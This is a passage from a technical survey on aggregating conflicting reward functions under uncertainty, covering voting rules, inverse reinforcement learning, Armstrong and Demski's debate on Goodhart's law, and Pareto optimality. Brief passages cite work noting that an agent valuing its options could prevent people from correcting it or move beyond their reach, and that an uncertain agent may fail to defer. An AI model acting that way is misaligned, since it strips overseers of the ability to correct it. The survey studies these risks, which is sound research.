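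Nash voting was also bad at compromise. In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian scores were −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological scores were −4, −1 and 0. Like action C in the running example, diverting the trolley is acceptable under both theories, though not the best action under either. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the theory with the higher credence could always outvote the other. Variance normalisation chose it readily. For one decision with ten people on the track, it makes diverting the trolley best at any credence in utilitarianism from about 0.23 to 0.88.

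Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, a deterministic voting rule must be a dictatorship if it never picks an action that every voter ranks below another and if irrelevant options never change its choice. Variance normalisation meets the first condition but breaks the second, as the doomsday action shows. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting does the reverse, but they have not proved it.

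Voting can also divide an agent's time between rewards. In *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, Shelton considers a home entertainment system that residents reward by turning a dial. A resident who gives rewards twice as large should not get twice as much control. Shelton's algorithm gives each source of reward a fixed amount of voting effort to distribute over situations, and the average of the votes sets the probability of each action. The solution is again a Nash equilibrium.

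In one of Shelton's tests, two loops meet at a junction, and each source rewards the agent for going round a different loop. An agent that maximises the sum picks one loop and stays in it forever. With voting, most of each source's votes go to the junction, where the two sources conflict, and the agent chooses a loop at random each time it passes. By symmetry, the total reward is the same either way, but voting divides it between the sources. If one source leaves, the agent adapts to the other without further training. The algorithm assumes that each source has a single ideal policy, and Shelton expects it to need changes for tasks where a source has several very different ones.

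### Disagreement that is only noise

Averaging makes most sense when the rewards differ only by chance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) assumes one underlying reward, which is a linear function of features of each state and action. Each of many teachers acts optimally for a copy of this reward with random noise in the coefficients. (Developers who train one language model on many people's pooled comparisons rely on a similar assumption.) If an agent could read the teachers' reward functions and the noise had a mean of zero, averaging the functions over more teachers would gradually cancel the noise.

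But the agent sees only the teachers' behaviour, so it has to average that. Two established algorithms find a policy whose feature totals match the teachers' average. Returns are linear in those totals, which lets Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with enough teachers and long enough demonstrations, this policy gets nearly the same return under the underlying reward as picking a teacher at random and copying them throughout.

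A randomly chosen teacher's policy is close to optimal when the noise is small, but the bound on its gap from optimal grows in proportion to the number of features, and adding teachers does not close the gap. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better, even with unlimited data. To prove this, Noothigattu and colleagues construct a problem in which the teachers divide equally among three actions although one action is best. A different underlying reward, with a different best action, leads to the same division, so no algorithm can tell from the teachers' behaviour which action is best.

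Their experiments show how a majority of teachers can be wrong. An agent chooses once among three actions whose underlying rewards are 2, $2-\delta$ and $2-\delta$. The best action scores moderately on two features, while each of the others scores highly on one feature and badly on the other. A teacher whose coefficients slightly favour one feature will prefer the action that scores highly on it. Similarly, most weights in the running example favour A or B when the compromise is only slightly better than a coin toss. With a noise level of 1 and $\delta$ near 1, about a third of the teachers choose each action, so copying one at random earns about 1.3 instead of 2. At smaller values of $\delta$, the most popular action is usually a wrong one, though choosing it loses less reward.

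For tasks with a single state and Gaussian noise, they offer a better method, which searches for coefficients that would make teachers choose each action as often as they actually did. With 500 teachers, it always or almost always found the best action unless $\delta$ was extremely small or the noise was extremely large. It succeeded even when hardly any teachers chose that action. They know of no equivalent method for tasks with many states.

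### Disagreement that shows a source is wrong

Sources can also disagree because one of them rests on a mistaken assumption. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A program that learns from her words will be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her actions will be just as confident about cake. At least one of them is wrong. Perhaps Alice mentioned toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she means to eat healthily and gives in to temptation.

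The standard Bayesian way to combine the two sources is to multiply their likelihoods. When the sources conflict this badly, every candidate reward is very unlikely according to one of them, and the result depends on the extreme tails of two models, at least one of which is faulty. Adding the rewards doesn't help either, because it produces a single reward that doesn't show the conflict. It can even undo something the sources agree on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues construct a case in which maximising either reward leads to a state with a certain feature, but maximising their sum leads to a state without it.

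They argue that the agent should end up less certain than either source. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a whole distribution over rewards. To draw one reward from it, the program

1. picks a random proportion $b$,
2. simulates a set of behaviour in which a share $b$ comes from an agent that optimises the first reward and the rest from an agent that optimises the second, and
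3. uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that would explain the whole set.

Behaviour that is optimal for a reward drawn in this way lies between the behaviours that are optimal for the two sources' rewards. Following such a reward therefore never yields less true reward than following the worse of the two sources. Both guarantees are for a planner that chooses better actions more often, which can come arbitrarily close to always choosing the best.

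That helps little if both sources are partly wrong. A variant, MIRD-IF, also considers rewards that take each feature's coefficient from either source, which allows for independent errors in different features.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested both methods and five simpler ones, including plain addition, in a small simulated kitchen, with five random seeds per test. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it cannot reverse any step. Its planner penalises actions that would reduce what the agent could later achieve under the rewards in the distribution, so an uncertain agent should stop before destroying an option it might need.

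In one test, one source gave 3 for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. If both high numbers are errors, pasta is the right choice, so a cautious agent should save the flour. MIRD-IF did so, while MIRD made dough, which is useful for cake and toast but not for pasta. Adding the rewards led the agent to make cake or toast straight away. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also considered the opposite standard, under which an agent that trusts the sources should make dough, since neither source on its own would lead to pasta. MIRD met this standard and MIRD-IF did not. How cautious the agent should be depends on what kind of error one expects, which one cannot tell from the two rewards alone.

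In another test, one source gave a reward of 1 for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. The desired behaviour was to make dough and then stop. Adding the rewards always led to toast, because its reward was larger. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to make toast, but they sometimes did nothing. When both sources favoured cake, every method made it except one that put Gaussian noise around the average, because the noise left about a 22 per cent chance that cake was bad.

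These tests are very small, and the researchers decided by hand what counted as correct, but they do show how the two kinds of disagreement differ in practice. Averaging works well when many sources scatter around a common centre. When two confident sources are far apart, averaging them makes the agent confident when it has the most reason to be uncertain.

### When the agent can learn the true reward

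If an agent can discover the true reward before acting, it can follow a different policy for each reward, so the mean-reward identity fails. In the running example with c = 7 and even odds, the agent's best choice without further information is C, which earns 7. If it can first ask which reward is true, it can choose between A and B accordingly and always earn 10. Asking is worthwhile if it reduces the agent's reward by less than 3. When c is 4, this threshold rises to 5 because C is no longer a good compromise.

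Since $V$ is convex, free information can never lower the expected return, but it raises it only if the weights it can lead to lie on both sides of a corner of $V$. Suppose an answer moves the weight from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. When c is 7, the agent takes C in both cases, so the answer is worthless. When c is 4, the agent takes B at 0.4 or A at 0.6 and earns 6 instead of 5.

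Waiting can also pay. Let the agent postpone its choice at each step, with a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose that someone reveals the true reward with probability $p$ per step. Waiting until the reveal has an expected value of

$$\frac{0.9\,p \times 10}{1 - 0.9(1-p)}.$$

This beats acting immediately if $p$ is above about 0.26 when c is 7, or above about 0.11 when c is 4. An agent that maximised the average reward would never wait, because under that reward waiting only delays the same payoff.

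Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, work this out for Markov decision processes in general. A driver who has no passenger yet, for example, does well to wait somewhere that is convenient for many likely customers. They prove that the value of a policy splits into the average reward the agent collects before the reveal and its ability, from wherever it then is, to pursue whichever reward turns out to be true. If the reveal has the same probability $p$ at every step, the best behaviour until then is optimal for a single ordinary reward function,

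$$r'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar r(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[V_i^*(s)\big],$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $V_i^*(s)$ is the best return from state $s$ under reward $i$, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ averages over the possible rewards. The uncertainty collapses into one reward again, but this one also pays the agent for keeping its options open. If the reveal never comes, $p$ is 0 and only the average reward is left.

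Their model assumes that the agent can't affect when the reveal happens. Turner and colleagues point out that this may be untrue where people and the agent share an environment. An agent that values its options could prevent people from correcting it, or wander too far away for them to reach it easily. In assistance games such as the one in *AssistanceZero*, the agent's behaviour can affect how much it learns.

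The identity also fails if the agent can make several attempts and only the best one counts. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, note that standard training on a distribution of rewards often collapses a policy to average behaviour. Their method draws several actions from the policy, scores each with a randomly chosen reward function and keeps only the highest score. They prove that if the reward functions are equally likely and each gives 1 to a different action and 0 to all others, the best policy for two or more draws chooses each rewarded action equally often.

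In the running example with even odds and two draws, a fair coin between A and B earns an expected 7.5 when c is 4, because there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one draw is the right action. When c is 7, the best policy takes A and B 30 per cent of the time each and C otherwise, and earns an expected 7.9. These policies suit a program that offers a user several answers to choose from. If the user sees only one answer, the coin earns 5, which is no better than before, and the second policy earns 5.8, which is less than always taking C would earn.

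## Whether conflicting rewards can accept the same rule in advance

When two rewards conflict, maximising their average can mean pursuing only one of them because its weight is slightly higher. People often agree to rules with one-sided results, such as drawing lots, provided they agree before they know the result. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that conflicting rewards can be in a similar position, because maximising the average can be optimal for each of them when judged ex ante, before the weights are known.

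Because a reward function can't agree to a rule, we can imagine that each one has an advocate who cares only about the expected return under that function. We can then ask which rules both advocates would accept.

### The three-square corridor

Armstrong's example is a robot in a corridor of three squares. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. The left reward function gives 1 for every turn in the left-hand square, the right reward function gives 1 for every turn in the right-hand square, and neither gives anything for the middle. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1 per cent to the left reward and 49.9 per cent to the right, and it will never get more evidence. Staying left has an expected reward of 0.501 per turn and staying right has 0.499, so the robot goes left and stays there forever. It then scores nothing on the right reward, although that reward is almost as likely to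 be the true one.

The robot could instead shuttle between the two ends. A round trip takes four turns, one at each end and two in the middle, so the robot earns an average of 0.25 a turn on each reward. Once the weights are known, the advocate for the right-end reward prefers this to staying left. Before then, neither advocate can tell whose reward will turn out likelier. If the chances are equal, the rule "maximise the likelier reward" gives each advocate an even chance of 1 or 0 a turn, for an expected 0.5, which is twice what shuttling earns.

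No rule can give both advocates more than 0.5, because the robot is never at both ends at once and the two rewards therefore add up to at most 1 a turn. However, maximising the *less* likely reward also gives each advocate an expected 0.5, and so does tossing a coin at the start.

### What the advocates sign

Both advocates accept a rule that turns weights into behaviour. If $F(w)$ is the policy that the rule prescribes for weight $w$, the advocate of reward $i$ judges the rule by

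$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[J_i(F(w))\big],$$

where the average runs over the weights that might come up. Neither the rule nor this average commits the right advocate to liking the policy "stay left". A rule that sent the robot left whatever the weights were would give the right advocate an expected 0, and they would refuse it. Once the weights are out, the right advocate can only be held to an earlier agreement.

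The comparison with shuttling also makes the rule look too good, because a shuttling robot wastes half its turns walking. If the robot stays $n$ turns at each end before crossing, each reward earns $n/(2n+2)$ a turn, which is 0.45 for blocks of 10 turns and 0.495 for blocks of 100. (With discounting, the end that the robot visits first earns slightly more. At $\gamma = 0.999$ and blocks of 100 turns, the discounted averages are 0.52 and 0.47.) Long blocks therefore nearly match the 0.5 without a gamble, so an advocate with even a slight dislike of risk would choose them. The corridor is thus a weak argument against sharing the robot's time between the ends, although it does show that frequent crossing wastes turns.

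### Whether the weights carry information

The advocates have so far treated the weights as a lottery. If the weights are probabilities, they should also be evidence about which reward is true. Suppose the weights are always 80/20, one way or the other, and calibrated, so that a reward with a weight of 0.8 is the true one in 80 per cent of cases. Maximising the likelier reward then earns an expected 0.8 a turn under the true reward. A coin toss earns 0.5 and maximising the less likely reward earns 0.2, so the three policies are no longer tied.

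It now matters whether an advocate cares about a reward in every case or only when it is the true one. The same rule suits both kinds of advocate in the corridor, but not in the running example with c = 7. Suppose the weight on reward 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Maximising the weighted average then means taking C for weights between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise taking whichever of A or B is better under the more likely reward.

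- An advocate who cares in every case expects $0.4 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5.8$, and would rather have C every time, which earns 7.
- If the weights are calibrated, an advocate who cares only when their reward is true expects 7.9, because a true reward tends to have a high weight. Taking C every time still earns 7.

Armstrong's argument therefore supports the weighted average when the weights are calibrated probabilities. But if two owners are both affected by the result and their bargaining shares are drawn by lot, they would do better to agree in advance to ignore the shares and maximise the unweighted sum of their rewards.

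Calibration can also fail by giving the true reward too little weight, which does the most harm. If the true reward is rated the likelier one with probability $q$, the corridor rule earns $q$ a turn under it. At $q = 0.3$ a coin toss would do better, and below 0.25 even shuttling would. Armstrong thinks this underweighting is usual when people worry about a badly specified reward, because they expect the true reward to be complicated and many learning methods give complicated hypotheses less weight.

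The rule does even worse if an opponent who knows it can choose which reward is true. The opponent always picks the less likely one, so the rule earns nothing, while a coin toss still earns 0.5. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves a related limit. If the human has $M$ possible signals for $M+1$ possible preferences, an adversary that adapts to the players can always choose a preference that the assistant will guess with probability below one half. In hindsight the players could have averaged $M/(M+1)$ per round, so they fall short of that by at least $(M-1)/(2M+2)$ per round, or one sixth when there are two signals, however long they play. The paper's learning guarantees therefore assume an adversary that does not react to the players.

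One remedy is to let the agent correct the weights for known human biases. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, describes a robot that loses 1 point per turn until it reaches a flag, and 10 points for crushing an object that people value. Its designers guess that they value one object in twelve. After some accidents they raise the estimate to one in nine, then stop at one in six. In hindsight, they value one in three. A robot that noticed the designers always guess too low could go straight to one in three. It would then take up to three extra turns to avoid an unknown object, instead of the one extra turn it would accept at one in six. This works if the designers' mistakes follow a pattern and the robot sees enough of them.

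### Easier rewards, compromises and antagonism

The corridor's two rewards are equally easy to satisfy. If the right-hand square were worth 3 under the right reward, the robot would go right whenever that reward had a weight above one quarter. With weights that are always 60/40 one way or the other, it would always go right, so the left advocate would refuse the rule. Armstrong proposes putting the rewards on a common scale beforehand, though he grants that no standard method is ideal (Ecoffet and Lehman's "doomsday" action shows one way such rescaling can go wrong). The problem grows with the number of candidate rewards. Among thousands, a few will be unusually easy to satisfy, and an agent that maximises the average will pursue those unless they are very improbable.

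The corridor's rewards are also mutually exclusive, since no square gives a reward under both functions. Armstrong adds squares that relax this in two ways. The table shows the reward for one turn in each kind of square.

| Square | Left reward | Right reward | Average at 50.1/49.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Compromise, leaning left | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6002 |
| Compromise, leaning right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5998 |
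| Antagonistic, favouring left | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.7016 |
| Antagonistic, favouring right | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6984 |

Adding only the compromise squares makes the robot settle on the one that leans left. It moves to the left end only when the left reward's weight exceeds 0.625. A small error in the weights then lowers either reward by at most 0.2 a turn, and each advocate expects about 0.6 in advance, so maximising the average seems much less harsh.

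With the antagonistic squares, the robot chooses the one worth 1.5 and −0.1. This leaves the right reward lower than if the robot had never moved. Both advocates would still accept the rule in advance, because an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 has an expected value of 0.7. If the corridor has both kinds of square, the robot ignores the compromises at nearly even weights. Because the advocates consider only averages, they would also accept squares worth 101 and −99, which have an expected value of 1, so their agreement does not protect a reward from disaster.

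### Diminishing returns

Armstrong says "stay left forever" seems wrong because people's values are not linear. Twice as much friendship does not make up for having no fun. To model this, he makes the reward for the robot's $n$th turn on a square proportional to $1/(\log n + 1)$, so it falls with each turn spent there. With natural logarithms, the reward is 1 on the first turn, 0.30 on the tenth and 0.13 on the thousandth.

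The decline is very slow, but with any discount factor below 1 and any positive weights, the best policy now visits both ends infinitely often. If the robot stayed left forever, the reward there would fall towards zero, and so would the discounted total of its future rewards. A visit to the right-hand square would still be worth as much as before, so crossing would eventually give a higher discounted total than staying.

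The robot can visit a square infinitely often and still visit it very rarely. If we ignore travel and discounting, the robot should divide its turns so that the next turn at either end has the same weighted value. The table shows the share of 10,000 turns that the right-hand square receives under three rates of decline.

| Pay for the $n$-th turn | Weights 50.1/49.9 | Weights 60/40 | Weights 80/20 |
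|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(\log n + 1)$ | 49% | 3% | 0.05% |
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 49.8% | 31% | 6% |
| $1/n$ | 49.9% | 40% | 20% |

Under Armstrong's formula, a reward with a weight of 20 per cent gets about five turns in 10,000. Diminishing returns reliably prevent such neglect only if they set in fast enough. A designer who does not know the true reward may also not know how fast its returns diminish.

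GX-Chen and colleagues found an even spread best for a program that gives several answers. When the weights are equal, that spread remains optimal under any strictly increasing measure of success in which each further success adds less, however quickly the gains shrink.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (Armstrong, 2018) works through a larger example. An agent divides a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 variables, and each variable rises with the square root of what the agent spends on it. People care about 105 of the variables. The agent knows five of these, but doesn't know which 100 of the other 1,000 make up the rest. If its reward mentions only the five known variables, it spends 200 on each. If its reward is the average of all 105, it spends something on every variable, but almost nothing on a few "stiff" ones that cost 40 times as much to raise.

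Armstrong then makes the reward equal to the lowest of the 105 variables people care about, so that losing any one of them is ruinous. Once 40 of the variables are stiff, people almost certainly care about at least one of those, and the agent raises all 1,005 to the same level. The agent has the same uncertainty and maximises expected reward in both versions, but it behaves cautiously only when its designer has told it that value is fragile.

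### Demski's objections

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises it. For example, a school can raise test scores by teaching nothing but the test. In his April 2019 post, Armstrong claimed that an agent that properly accounted for all its uncertainty about the true reward would no longer have a Goodhart problem. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) gives several reasons to doubt this.

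A weighted average of slightly wrong rewards is itself slightly wrong. It may be closer to the true reward than the rewards it combines, and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to expect it to fail less badly in the end.

Nor does a reward's weight entitle it to a share of the results. The weight only sets a rate of exchange. Scale every reward to run from 0 to 1 and give the true one a weight of $w$. A plan that is perfect for all the other rewards and worthless for the true one scores $1-w$. If the only alternative is perfect for the true reward and worthless for the rest, it scores $w$, so below one half the true reward can end up with nothing. Above one half, it has a guarantee. Provided that some plan is perfect for the true reward, the agent's chosen plan must score at least $w$. A plan that earns $x$ under the true reward scores at most $wx + 1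 - w$, and therefore

$$x \;\ge\; 2 - \frac{1}{w}.$$

At a weight of 0.6 the true reward gets at least a third of its maximum, and at 0.8 at least three quarters.

This is a worst case, and Demski accepts that plausible candidates usually overlap with the truth, because they all have to fit the same evidence about people. But the overlap may be confined to familiar situations. With ten equally likely rewards, for example, a familiar plan might earn 0.8 under all of them. An unfamiliar plan that earns 1 under nine and 0 under the tenth would average 0.9. A powerful search will look for such plans, and there are far more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones.

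Demski also doubts that uncertainty leads an agent to compromise. If the agent is equally likely to be meant to make paperclips or staples, it might make a "stapleclip" that serves as both. Like action C in the running example, this is worth choosing only if it satisfies each reward more than halfway, so a stapleclip must use less than twice as much metal as a paperclip or a staple. Otherwise the agent makes only one of the two products and risks making the wrong one.

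The true reward may not be among the candidates, or there may be no true reward, as *The Specification Trap* argues on other grounds. Bayesian methods usually need one of their hypotheses to be correct to guarantee good results. Otherwise, the weights may never settle, however much evidence comes in, and they may not be calibrated. In one of Demski's examples, plans that the agent scores above 0.99 are really worth 0.5 on average. A learner that tracked its own errors would lower its scores for such plans and choose one scored just below 0.99, but ordinary Bayesian updating does not guarantee this correction.

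### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong agreed that the true reward has to be among the candidates. He replied that in his own research, a fixed procedure for building a reward from people's preferences *defines* the correct reward, so a large enough list of candidates will include it. Demski answered that an agent may have to work without such a large list in practice, and that people do not exactly have a reward function.

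Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold holds only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key variable would be disastrous, even a small weight on the true reward gives protection. For example, if the true reward drops to −100 when the variable is lost and the other scores stay the same, the bad plan scores $1 - w - 100w$, which is worse than $w$ for any weight above about 1 per cent.

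However, this protection depends on the scale. If the designer first rescales every reward to run from 0 to 1, as the premise of equal ease seems to require, the −100 becomes 0 and the veto disappears. The true reward is then safe only if some plan keeps the key variable while barely lowering the other rewards. Fragile values make such plans more likely, because a modest amount of each thing is enough to avoid disaster under the true reward. But if the rewards were not rescaled, a false candidate with a large enough penalty could also veto plans. Demski was reluctant to rely on assumptions about resources and preferred to look for assumptions about how far the candidates overlap.

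He also pointed out that an agent could maximise a weighted product of the returns, with the weights as exponents, and would then never reduce any candidate's return to zero for the sake of the others. In the corridor, such a robot would divide its time in proportion to the weights. With calibrated weights of 80/20 and negligible travel, the true reward would average $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ a turn instead of 0.8, because the robot always spends some time on each candidate.

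Armstrong's later posts try to show how much an agent can gain from knowing what kind of error to expect. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong (2019) writes the true reward as a proxy plus an error. If every error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in the average and the agent maximises the proxy, just as it would if it were certain the proxy was correct. But people who invoke Goodhart's law usually believe, more specifically, that maximising the proxy would be worse than some default policy. For example, a nail factory that maximised "straight pieces of metal" would eventually make very few nails.

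Call the default policy $\pi_0$, the proxy-maximising policy $\pi_V$, and the returns from the proxy and the error $J_V$ and $J_W$. The belief that $\pi_0$ is truly better then means that

$$J_W(\pi_0) - J_W(\pi_V) \;>\; J_V(\pi_V) - J_V(\pi_0) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The agent can discard every error that fails this test. The remaining errors no longer cancel, so the agent stops blindly maximising the proxy. A commenter objected that the agent might find a policy that exploits the proxy in another way, since the test rules out only one policy. The objection seems right unless the agent also knows how errors under similar policies are related.

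By 2021, the two positions were closer. Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, accepts that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if the agent's rewards leave out a variable that matters. If they include all the variables, he argues, it is enough to know roughly what role each one might play. Some are valuable in proportion to their amount, others are necessary, and others are disastrous if they go below zero. Suppose the agent believes that 10 variables out of 100 are necessary, but doesn't know which ones. Letting any one of the 100 fail destroys a tenth of the expected value. If 20 are actually necessary, the agent is half as careful as it should be, which is usually tolerable. It is a more serious error to treat a necessary variable as valuable in proportion to its amount, because the agent may then trade it away completely.

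Armstrong concludes that any good reason for a more cautious rule, such as maximising the minimum over the rewards, is information that the designer could build into the average. That is true in principle, but it assumes the designer can state the reason precisely enough to turn it into a reward.

### What recent formal work adds

Later work mostly confirms that the dispute is about the quality of the agent's beliefs. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, shows that maximising expected reward remains optimal, and free of predictable disappointment, if the agent's beliefs about the proxy's errors are right. In some of its examples, the likely size of the error varies between actions, so a very high proxy score mostly indicates a large error. The expected true reward therefore rises with the score only up to a point, then falls back towards the average, and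 an agent with correct beliefs picks an action with a moderate score. An agent with approximate beliefs maximises an approximation to the right objective, so Goodhart's law applies to that approximation too, and adding beliefs about the beliefs only moves the problem up another level.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies proxies that omit some of the features people care about. In one example, a world has an amount $x$ of happiness and $y$ of beauty, the true reward is $x + y$, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has about 3.32 of each. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness gives $x$ of about 4.25 and $y = 0$, which lowers the true reward if the world starts at (3, 3) but raises it slightly if the world starts at (2, 2). In general, if every feature uses up resources and the proxy always increases with the features it counts, optimisation eventually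 drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Neth notes that even a set of proxies can leave out a feature that matters. If all the proxies omit beauty, so does every weighted average of them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much an agent has to know about its designer's reward. In their model, the designer sends a message about the true reward, the agent builds a proxy from it, and a very capable agent then maximises that proxy. The proxy may be an average over any number of candidates, so the model covers mixtures. They prove that performing above a safety threshold requires at least

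$$\frac{D}{p}$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $D$ measures the gap between the safety threshold and what an agent would achieve with an arbitrary reward, and $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, taken for the most attainable outcome. If the threshold is 0.5 and the level for an arbitrary reward is 0.01, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer has to supply 2.3 million bits. The proof assumes that the rewards for different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one tells the agent nothing about the others. An extension allows outcomes to fall into groups with the same reward, but the groups must still be independent.

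This is consistent with the proof that averaging is optimal for an agent with correct beliefs, because in the model the agent fixes its proxy before it learns about the environment. The state of the world may be evidence about the true reward. If an agent finds that doing nothing leaves a power grid running, it has some reason to think that people want the grid to run. An agent that updated its weights correctly on such evidence could always choose to do nothing, so it would never expect to do worse than doing nothing. Marklund and colleagues list learning from the environment among their remedies, along with feedback and questions to the designer. They also prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with even a little information can improve on the status quo if it optimises weakly enough.

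An agent may not seek such information, however. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an agent that is uncertain about people's preferences may still fail to defer to them, either because it does not value learning or because it is not certain to learn what they really want. In the corridor, as in the running example, waiting for the answer can increase the total reward. If the answer comes after 100 turns, a robot that waits in the middle gets about 900 over 1,000 turns, compared with about 500 for one that goes left at once.

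*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the agent's uncertainty "specification uncertainty". With enough time, designers could in principle write down their own preferences, but they do not know in advance which specification would be right. The weights then have a clear meaning as probabilities about what the designers would eventually write, provided that there is something definite for them to write.

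Researchers who train language models have begun to replace the plain average with rules that penalise disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that several such methods amount to maximising a single effective reward, which in its pessimistic form is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model must stay to the original one. $\tilde r$ is close to the average reward when $\beta$ is very large, and approaches the lowest reward the agent considers possible as $\beta$ shrinks. In the running example with even weights and $\beta = 5$, actions A and B are each worth about 2.8, so the agent prefers C even when c is 4. Advocates who care only about averages would refuse this rule, because a coin toss between A and B gives each of them an expected 5.

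*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, instead of one fixed proxy. The method makes Demski's hope about overlapping candidates an explicit assumption, and its protection covers only rewards that satisfy that assumption.

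## Pareto-optimal policies and what weighted sums can reach

An average of conflicting rewards depends on weights. So does an agreement in advance, because the advocates have to consider which weights might come up. Pareto optimality, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, needs no weights because it compares policies one reward at a time. A policy $\pi'$ dominates a policy $\pi$ if it earns at least as much under every reward and more under at least one:

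$$J_i(\pi') \ge J_i(\pi) \text{ for every } i, \qquad J_j(\pi') > J_j(\pi) \text{ for some } j.$$

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no allowed policy dominates it. It is weakly Pareto-optimal if no allowed policy beats it on every reward at once, a weaker condition. Suppose the running example had a fourth action, D, worth (10, 3). D dominates A, which is worth (10, 0), so A is no longer Pareto-optimal. But A is still weakly Pareto-optimal, because no policy earns more than 10 under reward 1. As Qiu and colleagues point out, any policy that is best for one of the rewards is at least weakly Pareto-optimal.

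Without D, the Pareto-optimal policies in the running example depend on c and on whether the agent may randomise.

| | Only A, B and C allowed | Lotteries also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| c = 7 | A, B and C | A, B, C, and lotteries between C and either A or B |
| c = 4 | A, B and C | A, B, and lotteries between A and B |

A fair coin toss between A and B earns (5, 5). C dominates the toss when c is 7, and the toss dominates C when c is 4.

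### What Pareto optimality rules out and what it leaves open

In Armstrong's corridor, constantly shuttling between the two ends is not Pareto-optimal, because a robot earns more under both rewards if it stays longer at each end before crossing.

It is hard to justify following a dominated policy. Roijers and colleagues note that any scalarisation that increases with every reward, linear or not, gives the dominating policy a higher score. An agent that rejects a dominated policy can always switch to a Pareto-optimal one that dominates it. Such a policy exists, and not only an endless series of ever better ones, because the attainable set of return vectors is closed and bounded. Among the vectors that at least match the rejected policy on every reward, one therefore has the largest sum, and no policy dominates a policy with that vector.

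Pareto optimality also doesn't depend on the units of each reward function. Doubling a reward function changes its effective weight in a sum, but not which policies dominate which. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, give this as a reason to work with the whole Pareto front instead of fixing weights at the start.

However, Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, because a policy that pursues only one reward can meet it no matter how poorly it does on the others. Keeping the robot at the left end forever is Pareto-optimal because no other policy earns as much under the left reward. In the running example, A would remain Pareto-optimal even if another action earned (9.9, 9).

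Pareto optimality rules out fewer policies as the number of rewards grows. Among 1,000 policies whose returns are independent random draws from a continuous distribution, on average about 7 are Pareto-optimal with two rewards, about 157 with five, and about 765 with ten. If the agent may randomise, there are usually infinitely many Pareto-optimal policies. Hayes and colleagues advise designers to start from whatever they know about the user's preferences, because the full Pareto front is often too large to compute and contains many policies the user would never want.

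Assuming fairness narrows the choice considerably. Roijers and colleagues describe a version in which, if two policies have the same total return, the one that divides it more evenly is better. In the running example, this leaves only C when c is 7 and only the fair coin toss when c is 4. But the assumption again requires a common scale, since applying it means adding the returns and comparing their sizes.

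### The weighted-sum theorem

Pareto optimality is defined without weights, but any policy that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal. If the agent may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy also maximises some weighted sum with strictly positive weights.

Proving that positive weights are enough takes only a few lines. Suppose $\pi$ maximises the weighted sum but some policy $\pi'$ dominates it. Multiply each inequality $J_i(\pi') \ge J_i(\pi)$ by its weight and add them up. At least one inequality is strict and its weight is positive, so

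$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi') > \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi),$$

which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ is a maximiser. This argument works for any set of policies, with or without randomisation.

If some weights are zero, the strict inequality may be multiplied by zero and disappear, so the maximiser is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto-optimal. For instance, with all the weight on reward 1, A and D tie at 10, but an agent that picks A gets 3 fewer units of reward 2 than it would with D. Critch and Russell's version of the theorem, for two principals, allows zero weights. When a weight is zero, their condition guarantees only weak Pareto optimality.

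The converse depends on the attainable set being convex. Let $v$ be the return vector of a Pareto-optimal policy, and let $U$ be the set of all vectors, attainable or not, that exceed $v$ on every reward.

1. No attainable vector lies in $U$, because a policy with that vector would dominate the original one.
2. Both sets are convex, and a flat surface (a straight line if there are two rewards) can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. So there are numbers $a_1, \dots, a_k$, not all zero, and a number $b$ such that $\sum a_i x_i$ is at most $b$ for every attainable vector $x$ and at least $b$ for every $x$ in $U$.
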